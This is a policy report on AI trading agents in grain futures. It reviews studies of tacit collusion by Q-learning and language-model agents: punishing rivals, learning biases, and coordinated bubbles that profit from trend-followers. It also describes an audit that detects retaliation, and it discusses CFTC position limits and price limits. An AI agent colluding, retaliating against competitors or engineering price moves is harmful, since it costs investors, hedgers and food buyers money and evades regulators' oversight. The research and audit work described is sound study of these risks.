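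Each experiment ran 1,000 sessions, and a session ended only when neither program had changed its strategy for a million rounds. In every market tested, profits settled between the competitive level and the cartel level. With two traders, many information-insensitive investors and little noise, profits settled about 75 percent of the way from the competitive level to the cartel level. Because a full cartel earns only an eighth more than competing traders, the programs' profits were about 10 percent above the competitive level.

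The agents' profits were highest when noise was very low or very high. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, describes this as collusion at both extremes but not at moderate noise levels. When agents colluded more, liquidity was lower and prices reflected less of the news. Adding traders weakened the collusion, which suggests that it is less of a risk in a market with many well-informed firms.

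### Punishment in quiet markets

The U-shape arises because the programs trade cautiously for two reasons. When noise is low and there are many information-insensitive investors, the programs use a price-trigger strategy. Each trades cautiously as long as the last price change was about as large as cautious trading would produce. After a larger change, both trade aggressively for a round or two and earn less.

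The programs learn this by trial and error, not by reasoning. Early in training, when rivals act at random, large orders earn the most, so the programs start by favoring them. Once both programs trade aggressively all the time, large orders earn less than expected, and the programs lower their estimates of the profit from them. The programs then learn that small orders do better after a moderate price move. Small orders lead to another moderate move, so the habit reinforces itself. After a large move, aggressive trading is still the best choice, and this serves as the punishment.

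Dou and colleagues tested this by adding an unexpected noise order after training had ended. An order equal to 0.25 percent of a program's usual trade had no effect on the next round. Orders of 2.5, 11.5 and 15 percent all set off about the same amount of aggressive trading, which is what a threshold would produce. When the researchers forced one program to trade more, both programs traded aggressively in the next round and both lost profit. When the researchers hid the previous price from the programs, the extra profit disappeared. Together, these results are good evidence that the threat of punishment kept the orders small.

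However, punishment was the main mechanism only while the noise traders' typical order was below about 3 units. That is less than 2 percent of the roughly 167 units that each competing trader orders per unit of news when there are as many information-insensitive investors as in the main experiments. Large orders in grain futures often come from index funds and hedgers with no secret news, so noise that low seems unlikely there.

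Dou and colleagues prove that price-trigger collusion is impossible when there are few information-insensitive investors, however low the noise. Informed traders need noise to conceal their orders. In Kyle's original market, they therefore place smaller orders when the noise falls, so a rival's extra order stays as hard to detect as before.

### A learning bias that discards large orders

In noisier markets the programs still held back, but nobody enforced it. They had learned to undervalue large orders.

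The random part of a trader's profit is −λux, where u is the noise traders' order and x is the trader's own, so doubling x doubles the swings. Suppose a large order earns 10 on average and a small one earns 9. After a run of bad luck, the program's estimate for the large order might drop to 7. The program then switches to small orders, and because it updates only the estimate for the order it placed, the estimate for the large order stays at 7. After a run of good luck, the estimate might instead rise to 13. The program then keeps placing large orders, and their results bring the estimate back down to 10. Because only the underestimate persists, the program ends up too cautious.

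If both programs make this mistake, they restrict their orders as a cartel would, and both earn more than if they had learned correctly. Dou and colleagues call this mechanism "artificial stupidity" and the punishment mechanism "artificial intelligence".

| Market | Why the programs held back | Response to a rival's forced larger order | Average profit per program | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
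| Many information-insensitive investors, little noise | Punishment | Traded aggressively | 54 | These investors |
| Many information-insensitive investors, much noise | Learning bias | None | 54 | These investors (88) and noise traders (20) |
| Few information-insensitive investors | Learning bias | None | 0.54 | Noise traders |

Profits are far smaller in the last market because everyone trades far less there. The first two rows have almost the same profit, so nobody could tell the two mechanisms apart by looking at profits alone.

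In quiet markets, programs that gave more weight to future profits colluded more, as expected if they were colluding to avoid later punishment. In noisy markets, this weighting made hardly any difference.

### Agents that plan to move the price

The same three economists have since given the programs the ability to plan, and the results are more worrying for food prices. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou 2026) describes simulated markets that include trend-followers. The informed programs learned to trade aggressively in the same direction, create a bubble and then sell out of it together. Suppose a rise in the price of wheat from $5.40 to $5.50 is justified. The programs buy until trend-followers join in and push the price to $5.70, then sell to them at a profit, and the price falls back to $5.50.

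This is harder to coordinate than holding back. Once the price is far above the true value, each program does best by selling before the others, and if one sells so early that no bubble forms, the others have little chance to punish it. The programs still coordinated without communicating, by following a more complicated set of price triggers. Goldstein presents an example in which they amplify a real rise in value and then let the price settle at its proper level.

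The strategy appeared when trend-following was strong, and it also works in reverse, pushing the price too low. An assessor who expects trading agents to plan ahead should therefore not assume that collusion always makes price moves smaller. But the profit depends on selling, so such a bubble should be short unless it also leads owners to hold grain back.

### Objections to calling it collusion

In *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Aaron Brown (2025) says he thinks the economists are misusing the word "collusion". He points out that colluding means having a secret agreement, usually for a wrongful purpose, while they themselves write that the programs have no agreement, communication or intent.

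Dou and colleagues define collusion by behaviour rather than communication. Traders collude if they earn more than they would by competing, and if each could gain in the short run by trading more, at the others' expense. They argue that a legal test based on communication will miss programs that reach the same result without it. Goldstein adds that regulators look for communication because people can hardly sustain collusion without it, but algorithms may be able to.

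Brown is right about the learning bias. Two human traders who buy too little because they once lost money would also meet the definition, and few people would call them a cartel. Dou and colleagues concede that the bias may not count as collusion in Calvano and colleagues' sense, but they reply that it does the same damage to the market. They are right about the damage, which is a good reason to study the bias but not to call it collusion. The price-trigger strategy is different, because each program holds back only as long as the price suggests that the other is doing so too.

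Hao Yang, discussing the paper at a workshop, doubted that real traders could train their programs this way (*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, 2025). Yang questioned whether firms train for so long, whether they have enough observations, and whether market conditions stay the same during training. The programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds. At one round per second of trading, the quickest would take over a year. But each round ends only when the true value becomes known, and for wheat the closest equivalent is a monthly USDA report. At one round a month, even the quickest program would need well over a million years.

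Dou and colleagues answer that hedge funds often train such programs in simulated markets before using them with real money. This addresses the time needed for training, but not changing conditions or, as with pricing programs, unfamiliar rivals. In the March 2025 version of the paper, they say that identical algorithms help both kinds of collusion but are not essential, and that firms could end up with similar algorithms by building on the same underlying models.

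That version also argues that no firm would switch to a better algorithm to escape the learning bias, because its rivals would follow and everyone's profits would shrink. This is unconvincing, because a fund that can earn more this year by switching will usually do so, even if others catch up later. It has even less reason to hold back if rivals do not react to its larger orders.

Yang also sees good news in the programs behaving much as economic theory predicts, because existing policies based on that theory should still be useful. Cautious learning can also be harmless or even helpful. In Yang's simulations of currency crises, speculators trained by Q-learning attacked less often and so triggered fewer crises. But Yang cites work by Colliard, Foucault and Lovo in which market makers trained in a similar way stop undercutting each other, which widens the gap between the prices at which a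 miller can buy and sell futures.

None of this evidence comes from a real market. Goldstein says that nobody has data on which traders use which algorithms, and defends the experiments by arguing that a program, unlike a person, does not know whether it is in a laboratory. The main doubt is whether the experimental market is realistic. A real wheat contract trades for months, its value is never announced, and the best-informed traders have different information from one another.

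### Copying a market and forcing a deviation

Tran and Yu's October 2026 audit tests whether agents with cartel-like results would punish a rival that deviated from the group's behavior. They copy a running simulated market, including each agent's history, its notes and all the random numbers still to come. In the copy, they force one agent to deviate for one round. Any later difference between the copy and the original, apart from small technical variations, must come from that deviation.

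Suppose two sellers both charge $1.81, and in the copy one of them has to charge $1.63. If the other seller charges $1.63 in the next round of the copy but $1.81 in the original, it has matched the full cut, and its response is 1. A seller that only wants the highest profit in the current round also lowers its price when a rival does, by 0.29 to 0.44 of the cut, so that response is the benchmark. In the trading market, the benchmark is zero. Tran and Yu count agents as punishing if their response exceeds the benchmark and the agent that deviates does not profit from it.

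They add three checks. They run agents that cannot be colluding, such as a lone trader or one that cares only about the current round. They run agents instructed to punish, to see whether the audit detects them. And they change the scale of the market, for example by multiplying all prices by ten, which should not affect how competitive a sensible agent is.

Q-learning sellers punished a price cut by responding with one 1.3 times as large, and the seller that cut first lost money. This confirms what Calvano and colleagues found.

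Q-learning traders in the standard Kyle market did not punish each other for deviating. Their orders were 86 percent of the way from the competitive level to the cartel level, but when one traded more, the other never reacted, and the deviation earned an extra 23 percent of a round's competitive profit. Programs set to maximize only the current round's profit restricted their orders even more, which the threat of later punishment cannot explain. The cause was the learning bias, which disappeared when Tran and Yu had the programs also update their estimates for orders they had not placed.

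This is consistent with the theory of Dou and colleagues, which also rules out punishment in the standard market. The two papers' results differ for markets with little noise. Tran and Yu's Q-learning traders responded only weakly to a deviation in those markets, and a trader still gained by deviating, whereas Dou and colleagues found in their tests that traders did not gain from small deviations. So the evidence that trading programs can enforce a cartel, even in the conditions that suit them best, is weaker than the evidence that pricing programs can.

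### What the audit found in language models

No language model in the trading market punished a rival unless Tran and Yu told it to. The models without any training in the market also earned no more than competing traders would, so they had no extra profit from collusion to protect. Some placed orders that looked cartel-like, but only because they adjusted too little to the size of the market. An agent that always orders 0.71 per unit of news looks competitive when the noise traders' typical order is 1. If that typical order doubles, competing traders would each order 1.41 per unit of news and cartel members 1.06, so the same agent orders less than a cartel member would.

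A small model that Tran and Yu trained against copies of itself had the same fault. It learned to order exactly the number given as the news in its instructions, or 1.00 per unit of news. In the market with twice the noise, this earned it about 15 percent more than competing traders would earn, as much as a full cartel. But it ordered the same amount when it traded alone and did not respond to any deviation, so judging it by profits alone would have led to a false finding of collusion.

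Agents instructed to punish deviations did so when they could see each other's orders. When one such model could see only the total of all orders, as in an anonymous futures market, its response was too weak to distinguish from zero, and deviating was profitable.

Of nine language models that set prices without further training, only GPT-5.2 punished a rival for cutting its price. It matched a 10 percent cut in full, while a seller interested only in current profit would have matched about 37 percent of it. But GPT-5.2 reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not clearly above the competitive level.

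This also casts doubt on some earlier evidence. Fish and colleagues inferred punishment partly from how an agent's price followed its rival's previous price, but Tran and Yu found the same pattern in a model whose objective covered only the current round, which gave it no reason to punish. What the agents write is also a poor guide to whether they punish, since several wrote about price wars or retaliation but only GPT-5.2 retaliated.

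Training can produce agents that punish. Tran and Yu used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, against different rivals and then paired it with a copy of itself.

| Rival during training | Profit of the pair, compared with competition | Response to a 10 percent price cut | Does the cut pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | About the same | None | No clear effect |
| One that copies its last price | 1.50 times | None | Yes |
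| One that often undercuts it | 1.49 times | Matches it in full | No |

The last two pairs both charge about twice their cost and earn nearly the same. In the first pair, each agent learned to expect a punishment that neither would carry out, so a competitor could undercut them immediately. The second pair is two copies of an agent that learned to match price cuts only because this was profitable against a rival that kept undercutting. When the copies compete with each other, matching price cuts keeps their prices high.

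The result in the table's last row is fragile. It appeared in four of nine training runs, and in the market where those pairs traded, price cuts of up to 5 percent could still be profitable. No language model discovered on its own the costly price war that would have stopped the rival from undercutting, because the models almost never tried one. When Tran and Yu added price wars to the training, the model learned them but used them mostly in situations like those where it had practised.

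Larger models or longer training might give different results. The trained models were small, and Tran and Yu tested only a few of the most capable ones. The audit would also miss an agent that ignores a single deviation but punishes a repeated one.

### Why the remedy depends on the cause

If agents punish each other for deviating, a regulator can try to make deviations harder to see, for example by keeping individual orders anonymous or publishing them later. More noise also makes deviations harder to see.

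Hiding orders would not correct a learning bias, because the agents are not watching each other, and more noise would make the bias worse. Dou and colleagues warn that limiting an algorithm's memory or complexity could also make it worse, because this prevents punishment but leads to poorer learning. Better training helps, such as updating the agent's estimates for orders it did not place. A firm has a good reason to do this on its own, since it can then trade more and keep the extra profit without provoking retaliation. Collusion from learning bias should therefore last only as long as all the important traders use weak algorithms.

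If an agent has a fixed habit, such as ordering the same amount in every market, the firm instead has to correct the agent's instructions or training. Testing the agent at several market sizes will show whether the correction worked.

An assessor could apply the audit to grain by asking firms to run their agents in a simulated wheat market with hedgers, storage and the kind of private news merchants have about export sales. One agent would have to buy 50 percent more than usual on that news for several rounds rather than one. If the other agents then trade more aggressively and the deviation loses money, the firms have a collusion problem. If the others don't respond, any unusual profits probably come from poor learning or habit. The agents should see only what a futures market would show them, because an agent that punishes rivals when it can watch their orders may be unable to do so in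 the Chicago market.

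## Setting position limits when many accounts use the same agent

A position limit caps the number of contracts a trader may hold or control, whatever the motive, so regulators can enforce it without running a separate experiment on each agent to find out whether it colludes. US regulators have limited grain positions since the 1930s. But each limit applies to one trader, and accounts that run the same agent usually belong to different people. Together, these accounts can hold many times the limit for a single trader.

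### What position limits are for

The purpose of position limits is clearest when a contract is about to expire. Suppose the grain stores approved for delivery hold 24 million bushels of wheat, enough to settle 4,800 contracts, and a trader who has bought 6,000 contracts demands delivery on all of them. The sellers of at least 1,200 contracts can't deliver and have to buy them back at whatever price the trader sets. This is called a squeeze. In a corner, the trader also buys up the wheat itself, so that sellers have nothing to deliver. Either way, the futures price rises far above what wheat is worth elsewhere and then collapses.

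The Commodity Exchange Act, the main US law on futures, targets "excessive speculation" that causes sudden or unreasonable price changes, but it doesn't define how much speculation is excessive. It directs the CFTC to prevent manipulation and excessive speculation while keeping enough liquidity for hedgers and leaving the market able to find the right price. These aims can conflict, because a limit low enough to stop speculators from moving the price may also stop them from taking the other side of hedgers' trades.

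### The limits on corn, wheat and soybeans

Limits are tightest in the spot month, which begins shortly before sellers can give notice of delivery. The CFTC sets the spot-month limit at no more than 25 percent of deliverable supply, meaning grain of an acceptable grade that could reach the delivery points in time. For corn, wheat and soybeans, the limit is 1,200 contracts, or 6 million bushels. In the squeeze above, that is a quarter of the available wheat, so under the limit one trader could not demand delivery of more wheat than is available.

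Outside the spot month, the CFTC starts from open interest. The limit is 10 percent of the first 50,000 contracts and 2.5 percent of the rest, according to FundApps' *CFTC position limits changes part 2*, a guide from a compliance software company:

limit = 0.10 × 50,000 + 0.025 × (open interest − 50,000).

| Contract | Spot month, now | Spot month, before 2021 | Other months, now | Other months, before 2021 |
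|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corn | 1,200 | 600 | 57,800 | 33,000 |
| Wheat (Chicago) | 1,200 | 600 | 19,300 | 12,000 |
| Soybeans | 1,200 | 600 | 27,300 | 15,000 |

The earlier figures are in the Code of Federal Regulations (2016). The current figures date from January 2021 and apply to a trader's net position, both in any single month and in all months combined. As of June 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix E to Part 150* (2021) showed no later amendment.

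A trader at the wheat limit of 19,300 contracts has futures on about 2.6 million tonnes, worth about $520 million at the April 2025 price. The formula gives that limit when open interest is 622,000 contracts, so the trader would hold about 3 percent of a market that size. The limit stays at 19,300 until the CFTC changes the rule, even if the market grows or shrinks.

Hedgers can exceed the limits. A merchant with 150 million bushels of wheat in storage can sell 30,000 contracts, well over the limit, because the futures offset the risk on grain the merchant owns. The exemption covers only the hedge, not the firm's other trades. If the merchant's trading agent sells another 20,000 contracts because it expects the price to fall, those count as speculation and exceed the limit even without counting the hedge. A merchant that uses one agent for both hedging and speculation therefore needs records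 that separate the two.

Exemptions can weaken limits. In 1989 Ferruzzi, an Italian grain company, used a hedging exemption to hold more than 20 million bushels of July soybean futures, when the ordinary limit was 3 million. The Chicago exchange feared a squeeze and ordered it to sell.

Banks that sold index investments to pension funds were also exempt from the ordinary limits, because they counted as hedgers when they bought futures to cover their own exposure. A US Senate subcommittee found in 2009 that regulators had authorised six index traders to hold up to 130,000 wheat contracts between them, when the ordinary limit would have allowed 39,000. So the limits barely restrained the traders who, according to the Masters hypothesis, caused the 2007–08 price spike. The CFTC has since ended this exemption, except where the bank's client is a genuine hedger.

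### From the 1936 Act to the 2020 rule

The Commodity Exchange Act of 1936 gave the government power to cap speculative positions. The first federal caps, set in 1938, limited a trader to 2 million bushels of futures in any one grain, and today's wheat limit is 48 times as high.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 directed the CFTC to extend position limits to many more commodities. The CFTC adopted a rule for 28 of them in 2011, but two industry associations sued, and a federal judge struck the rule down in September 2012. The CFTC had not first found that the limits were necessary, because it assumed that Congress had ordered it to impose them. The judge held that the law was ambiguous on this point and sent the rule back. The CFTC's *Aggregation of Positions* (2016) notes that new limits remained in effect for the grains that already had limits. These were the 33,000, 12,000 and 15,000 contracts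 in the table.

The CFTC proposed new versions in 2013, 2016 and early 2020. DSG (2016) compares the first two. For wheat outside the spot month, the proposed limit rose from 16,200 contracts to 32,800, and the final rule lowered it to 19,300. The formula hardly changed. Its 10 percent band went from ending at 25,000 contracts to ending at 50,000, which makes a difference of only 1,875 contracts. Nearly all the rest came from the estimate of open interest. A formula is therefore less objective than it looks, because the result depends heavily on which contracts the regulator counts.

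The commissioners approved the final rule in October 2020 by three votes to two. This time they found limits necessary for 25 commodities. Only nine farm contracts have federal limits outside the spot month, and the exchanges set their own limits for the other 16.

The current chairman, Michael Selig, is sceptical of such rules. Hagstrom reports in *CFTC Chair Signals Deregulatory Shift* that in July 2026 Selig listed position limits among the burdens Dodd-Frank had placed on farmers and ranchers. He called many of the post-crisis rules "unnecessary, duplicative, overly complex, and difficult to enforce". Hagstrom mentions no plan to change the limits, but Selig could act quickly because he is the only serving member of the five-seat commission.

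His complaint about cost is hard to reconcile with the agency's own estimate. The CFTC's *Agency Information Collection Activities Under OMB Review* (2026) estimates that about 776 firms and traders will spend an average of 15 hours a year on paperwork for position limits. This figure may understate the legal work, but most farmers never come near a limit of 96.5 million bushels.

### Whether limits make prices steadier

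There is a good argument that spot-month limits prevent squeezes, because a trader who can demand only a quarter of the deliverable grain cannot exhaust it alone. It is much less certain that the limits in other months make prices less volatile.

Comparing prices before and after a change in position limits reveals little about the effect of the limits. The CFTC raised the corn limit by half in January 2012, and that summer a severe drought hit the American Midwest. It raised the grain limits again in March 2021, and Russia invaded Ukraine within a year. Prices were volatile after both changes, for reasons that had nothing to do with position limits. Each change also applied to every trader in a market at once, so no group remained under the old limit for comparison.

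The CFTC could learn more from its confidential position records. If hardly any traders were close to 12,000 wheat contracts before March 2021, raising the limit to 19,300 can't have had much effect, and the later volatility isn't evidence about limits. If several were close and then bought more, researchers could examine how prices moved on the days they bought.

Research on 2007–08 gives a rough upper bound on how much tighter limits could have lowered prices. Gilbert estimated that index positions raised grain and soybean prices by 12 to 15 percent in early 2008. If the effect is proportional to the position, limits that halved those positions would have lowered prices by about 6 or 7 percent. His later work found no clear effect in corn or Chicago wheat, so limits might have had almost no effect on those prices.

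Position limits can also make a price move larger. Sato's results suggest that speculators steady prices when they can take the other side of hedgers' orders, but not when they are short of money. A speculator who has reached a position limit is similarly constrained. If millers rush to buy after a bad harvest report, a fund that has already sold the limit of 19,300 contracts cannot sell them more, even if it thinks the price is too high.

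Traders may also move a position instead of reducing it. In August 2006 the New York exchange told Amaranth, a hedge fund with enormous holdings in natural gas, to cut its position. Amaranth did so but bought similar contracts on a rival exchange that regulators did not then supervise in the same way. It collapsed the following month. The federal spot-month limit for natural gas now covers contracts of this kind. However, a trader who reaches the limit for cash-settled contracts on one exchange can still buy more on another, because the Code of Federal Regulations sets a separate limit for each exchange and another for similar private contracts.

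The best evidence that position limits harm liquidity comes from the European Union, which introduced limits on nearly all commodity derivatives in 2018. In 2020 ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, recommended applying them more narrowly because they were holding back new and thinly traded contracts. When a contract has few traders, each holds a large share, and a percentage limit stops them from trading just as the market is starting to grow. Chicago wheat does not face this risk, but a limit on groups of accounts could create the same problem for a new kind of agent with few competitors.

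### Forty accounts with one agent

Take an invented grain market with an open interest of 1.6 million contracts. The formula gives a limit of

5,000 + 0.025 × 1,550,000 = 43,750 contracts.

If forty unrelated people run the same trading agent in separate accounts, and each account buys 10,000 contracts, each holds less than a quarter of the position limit. Together they hold 400,000 contracts, which is 25 percent of the market and more than nine times what one trader could hold.

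That is the worst case, in which every account buys. Suppose instead that each account is as likely to buy 10,000 contracts as to sell them. The formula from the stress estimate then gives the typical imbalance for different correlations between the accounts:

| Correlation | Typical net position (contracts) | Share of open interest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63,000 | 4% |
| 0.04 | 101,000 | 6% |
| 0.48 | 281,000 | 18% |
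| 1 | 400,000 | 25% |

At a correlation of 0.48, the forty accounts are equivalent to about two independent traders with 200,000 contracts each, which is more than the CFTC allows one trader to hold. At 0.04, they are equivalent to nearly 16 traders with about 25,600 contracts each, well within the limit. So whether the rules have a serious gap depends on the same unknown correlation as the stress estimate.

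Fewer accounts can pose a risk in the spot month. If the deliverable supply is 24 million bushels, five accounts with 1,200 contracts each can demand 30 million. A squeeze could happen without any user intending it, because a flaw in how the agent handles expiry dates might make every account running it fail to sell in time. Many brokers make small customers close their positions before delivery begins, which reduces the danger from retail accounts but not from funds.

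### Who controls the trading

Regulators have long known that a trader can avoid a limit by spreading contracts over several accounts. In early 1977, members of the Hunt family of Texas, with a company they owned, held about 23 million bushels of soybean futures in separate accounts, when the limit was 3 million per trader. The CFTC took them to court, and the judges treated the accounts as one position because the family had acted together.

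Under the current rule, CFTC regulation 150.4, a trader must add together all positions in accounts that the trader controls or in which the trader has a stake of at least 10 percent. If people trade under an express or implied agreement, their positions count as one.

The forty accounts each have a different owner, so ownership doesn't link them. Buying the same product isn't an agreement to trade together either, although there might be one if the users joined an online group and decided to have their agents trade wheat on the same day. The remaining possible link is common control, which depends on how the agent reaches the customer.

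| Party | What the party can do | Are the forty accounts one position? |
|---|---|---|
| User | Choose, instruct and stop one agent | No, each user controls one account |
| Agent service with authority to trade for its customers | Place orders in all forty accounts | Yes |
| Model developer | Change the model behind all forty agents, but place no orders | Unclear, probably not |
| Broker | Refuse orders and close accounts that run short of margin | Usually not |

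An agent service that trades under a power of attorney is in much the same position as a human adviser who manages forty accounts. It controls all of them, so the existing limit of 43,750 contracts applies to their total, which leaves each customer an average of 1,094. Under the exemption for independent account controllers (outside managers who trade without their clients' involvement), a client doesn't have to count the manager's other trading toward its own limit, but the manager still can't exceed the limit across all the accounts.

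If the same company instead sells software that each customer runs and can switch off, it can argue that the customers control the trading. The group limit then disappears, even though the agent, its orders and their effect on the price are the same. Companies therefore have a reason to sell software instead of managing accounts. CFTC staff may be encouraging this, because in September 2026 they granted relief to providers of "passive software" (Newsroom America, 2026). The relief may not cover trading agents, since a program that chooses its own trades does not seem passive.

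The model developer is the hardest case. The regulation covers anyone who controls trading "directly or indirectly", and a developer can change the behaviour of every account that uses its model overnight by updating it. But the developer doesn't know what the accounts hold and cannot tell them to buy wheat. A newspaper whose crop reports lead readers to trade has similar influence, and nobody would say it controls their accounts. Treating such influence as control would stretch the rule a long way, and a developer would probably challenge that interpretation in court.

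Brokers have an exemption for customer accounts and trading programmes as long as they keep their own trading separate. A broker that only lets customers connect an outside agent has even less control. A broker that built the agent and also traded for itself on the same signals would have more trouble keeping its positions separate from its customers'.

At a CFTC forum on 28 October 2026, Selig asked whether developers should have to register, who is responsible for an agent's actions and how regulators could identify the customer behind a trade. He also warned that agents built on similar models might make correlated trades, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents* (2026). WatersTechnology's *AI governance rules coming soon, says CFTC chair* reports that the agency may write rules for AI used in trading and advice. The published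 accounts of his remarks do not mention position limits.

### The rule on identical strategies

Since 2017, part of regulation 150.4 has required traders to combine positions in accounts or funds with "substantially identical trading strategies". The law firm Sidley explains that this rule applies only to a person who holds or controls positions in more than one such account. Each of the forty users has one account, so the rule does not apply to them.

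The rule on identical strategies was meant for investors who spread money over several similar funds. Suppose an investor owns 5 percent of each of 40 funds, all running one agent, and each fund holds 10,000 contracts. The ordinary ownership test does not count these stakes because they are below 10 percent. The rule on identical strategies counts stakes of any size, but only in proportion to the investor's share, according to Willkie's *CFTC Finalizes Position Aggregation Rules* (2016). The investor's total is therefore 40 × 500, or 20,000 contracts, which is less than half the limit, although the funds together hold 400,000. Even in full force, the rule does not measure how much the shared strategy can move the price, because it counts only each investor's stake.

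The rule is not in full force. In 2017, CFTC staff promised not to act against traders who ignore it, unless they deliberately use several accounts to get around the limits, according to the National Law Review. Staff renewed the promise in 2019, 2022 and 2025. Three associations of brokers, funds and asset managers (FIA, MFA and SIFMA AMG, 2025) asked for the latest renewal, arguing that it makes the exemptions workable and still lets the CFTC watch the market.

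Traders who want to have related positions counted separately would normally have to notify the CFTC. The agency's May 2026 notice confirms that nobody files these reports, because the staff letters excuse everyone. The CFTC can still question any trader who claims an exemption, but it must first know which traders are claiming one.

Another condition in regulation 150.4 may be more useful. A company that owns 10 percent or more of another can count their positions separately only if the two use trading systems that were developed separately and work independently. Sister companies that rent the same agent would have difficulty meeting this condition. The CFTC has already accepted that sharing a trading system can be a reason to count positions together, but only for companies already linked by ownership.

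### Limits in the EU and the UK

The EU narrowed the scope of its position limits in 2021 after ESMA's review. The limits now cover only farm commodities and the most heavily traded of the other contracts. National regulators set them. France's regulator, for example, sets the limit for milling wheat on Euronext in Paris.

For months other than the spot month, an EU regulator starts from 25 percent of open interest and adjusts for market circumstances, within a range of 2.5 to 35 percent for food. In the invented market, the starting figure is 400,000 contracts, so a single trader could hold as much as all forty accounts together. The lowest permitted limit would be 40,000, close to the US limit. The US formula leaves less to the regulator's judgement once it has an estimate of open interest. The European method makes it easier to tighten the limit on one crop or to leave it loose.

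In the EU, as in the US, commercial firms can get exemptions from position limits for hedges. The EU also exempts positions a trader takes on while meeting an obligation to supply liquidity, which would cover some market-making agents.

The UK inherited the EU's system and later replaced it. Since July 2026, exchanges have set the limits themselves, under the supervision of the Financial Conduct Authority, and only for a list of critical contracts. They must also set accountability thresholds. A trader who crosses one has to explain the position and may have to reduce it, but has not automatically broken a rule.

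The UK's reform was partly a response to the nickel crisis of March 2022, when the price in London more than doubled within hours. A Chinese producer had bet heavily on a lower price, mostly through private contracts with several banks and brokers. Each bank or broker saw only its own part of the bet, and the exchange also saw only a part. Forty accounts using the same agent would be hidden in a similar way, except that even the account holders would not know about one another.

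Both systems add up positions within a corporate group. Neither has a rule that combines unrelated accounts because they run the same agent, so London and Paris have the same gap as Chicago.

### Ways to limit the group

Treating all accounts that run one agent as a single trader would be much too strict. If the forty accounts in the example had nothing in common and each chose at random whether to buy or sell, their net position would still exceed the limit of 43,750 contracts about 43 percent of the time. If a thousand customers shared that limit, each would have an average of 44 contracts to use. A miller who hedges with ten contracts and has never needed an exemption might need one once other customers had used up the limit. The agent's provider would also have to decide whose orders to refuse.

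A regulator could instead shrink each account's limit as the group becomes larger and more alike:

limit per account = L ÷ [1 + (N − 1)ρ],

where L is the ordinary limit, N is the number of accounts and ρ is the correlation between them. For forty accounts, this gives about 2,200 contracts each if ρ is 0.48 and 17,100 if it is 0.04. The formula treats the group fairly as a whole, but it would be miserable to trade under. A user's limit could fall by half because other people had signed up, or because someone had revised the estimate of ρ.

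Limits by strategy would cover people who run similar agents from different companies, but the regulator would have to define "similar". Fund managers called "substantially identical" too vague when the CFTC proposed it, and the phrase is even vaguer for a language model, because changing one sentence in its instructions can change its strategy. If the regulator measures similarity by the trades themselves, the limits will also cover many traders who don't use agents, such as farmers, who tend to sell futures at the same time of year because their crops ripen together.

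The least damaging option is probably a threshold like the UK's, applied to the net position of all accounts on one model. In the invented market, it might be 160,000 contracts, or 10 percent of open interest. Forty independent accounts would cross it less than 1 percent of the time. At a correlation of 0.48, the typical imbalance would be 281,000 contracts, far above the threshold. Crossing it would not break a rule, but it would let the CFTC ask the provider what the agents were responding to and, if necessary, tell the largest speculative accounts to stop adding to their positions.

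Stopping new purchases is safer than ordering sales, because forced sales could cause the kind of price move the regulator is trying to prevent. To cut their holdings from 400,000 contracts to 160,000, the accounts would have to sell 240,000. If every 40,000 contracts move this market by 1 percent, selling that many quickly would lower the price by 6 percent, and farmers who were about to hedge their harvest would get the lower price.

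Hedges should not count towards the threshold. If millers make up most of the buyers, a large net position may only mean that many of them use the agent to hedge. The regulator could exclude accounts that already have a hedging exemption, and ask small commercial users for a simple declaration instead of a full application.

The CFTC needs the order label described earlier before it can do any of this, because it must know which accounts run on which model. Even with the label, a company could sell one model under several names, and users could download an open model and leave the label blank. A threshold that only triggers questions would give companies and users less reason to hide a model's identity than a strict limit would. The CFTC could begin with the agent services that already trade for their customers, since the control test covers them now and they know which accounts they run.

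A position threshold would also be too slow for a sudden burst of orders. In the stress estimate, the 50 accounts each used only about a tenth of the wheat limit but had a typical combined imbalance of 70,000 contracts. That would cross a threshold of 10 percent of open interest, about 62,000 contracts in wheat, but the accounts could buy and sell again before anyone at the CFTC had responded.

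## Choosing trading halts, algorithm controls and conduct rules

Safeguards against a sudden burst of orders have to work automatically. Grain exchanges already use daily price limits and short trading pauses for this. Other measures, such as testing, apply before an agent trades, and some punish a firm afterwards. Grain reserves work outside the exchange. Each measure suits a different kind of failure, and most can backfire.

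### Daily price limits

A daily price limit stops a futures price from moving more than a set amount above or below the previous day's settlement price. Trading can continue at the limit price, but when wheat has risen by the full amount and everyone expects it to go higher, hardly anyone sells. Traders then call the market "locked".

The Chicago exchange resets its price limits every May and November, based on the average price over about nine weeks, according to Grainews' *Daily price limits revised for CBOT grains futures* (2015). Each limit is 7% of that average, rounded to the nearest five cents. RRFN's *CME adjusts daily price limits* (2025) gives the November 2025 limits as 30 cents a bushel for corn, 70 for soybeans and 35 for wheat. New limits took effect on 1 May 2026, with the next reset due on the first trading day of November, according to CME Group's *Resetting of Price Limits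 for Grain and Oilseed Futures* (2026), so the November 2025 figures are only a guide to the current ones. If wheat averaged $5.40 a bushel, for example, its limit would be 40 cents.

When at least two of the main contract months settle at the limit, the limit rises by 50% the next day. For wheat, a 35-cent limit becomes 55 cents after rounding up. Contracts about to expire have no limit, because their price has to converge with the spot price.

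A limit also gives brokers time to collect margin. A 30-cent move in corn costs a trader on the wrong side $1,500 a contract, slightly more than the $1,430 deposit in the earlier example. The loss can't grow until the next session, so the broker has until then to collect the money.

The 5 percent price rise in the stress estimate is 27 cents, so a 35-cent limit would not have affected it. The limit would have interrupted the 17.5 percent rise, which is 95 cents, but with the expanded limit wheat could still have risen that far on the third day. If the cause was a misread crop report, somebody would probably have noticed by then.

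The main objection is that a price limit may pull the price toward it, which economists call the magnet effect. Suppose wheat is up 30 cents, the limit is 35, and a miller still needs ten contracts. The miller might wait on an ordinary day, but buys at once when the market is about to lock. Everybody else in that position does the same, which takes the price to the limit. Trading agents might buy early more uniformly than people do, since they can all read the exchange's rulebook.

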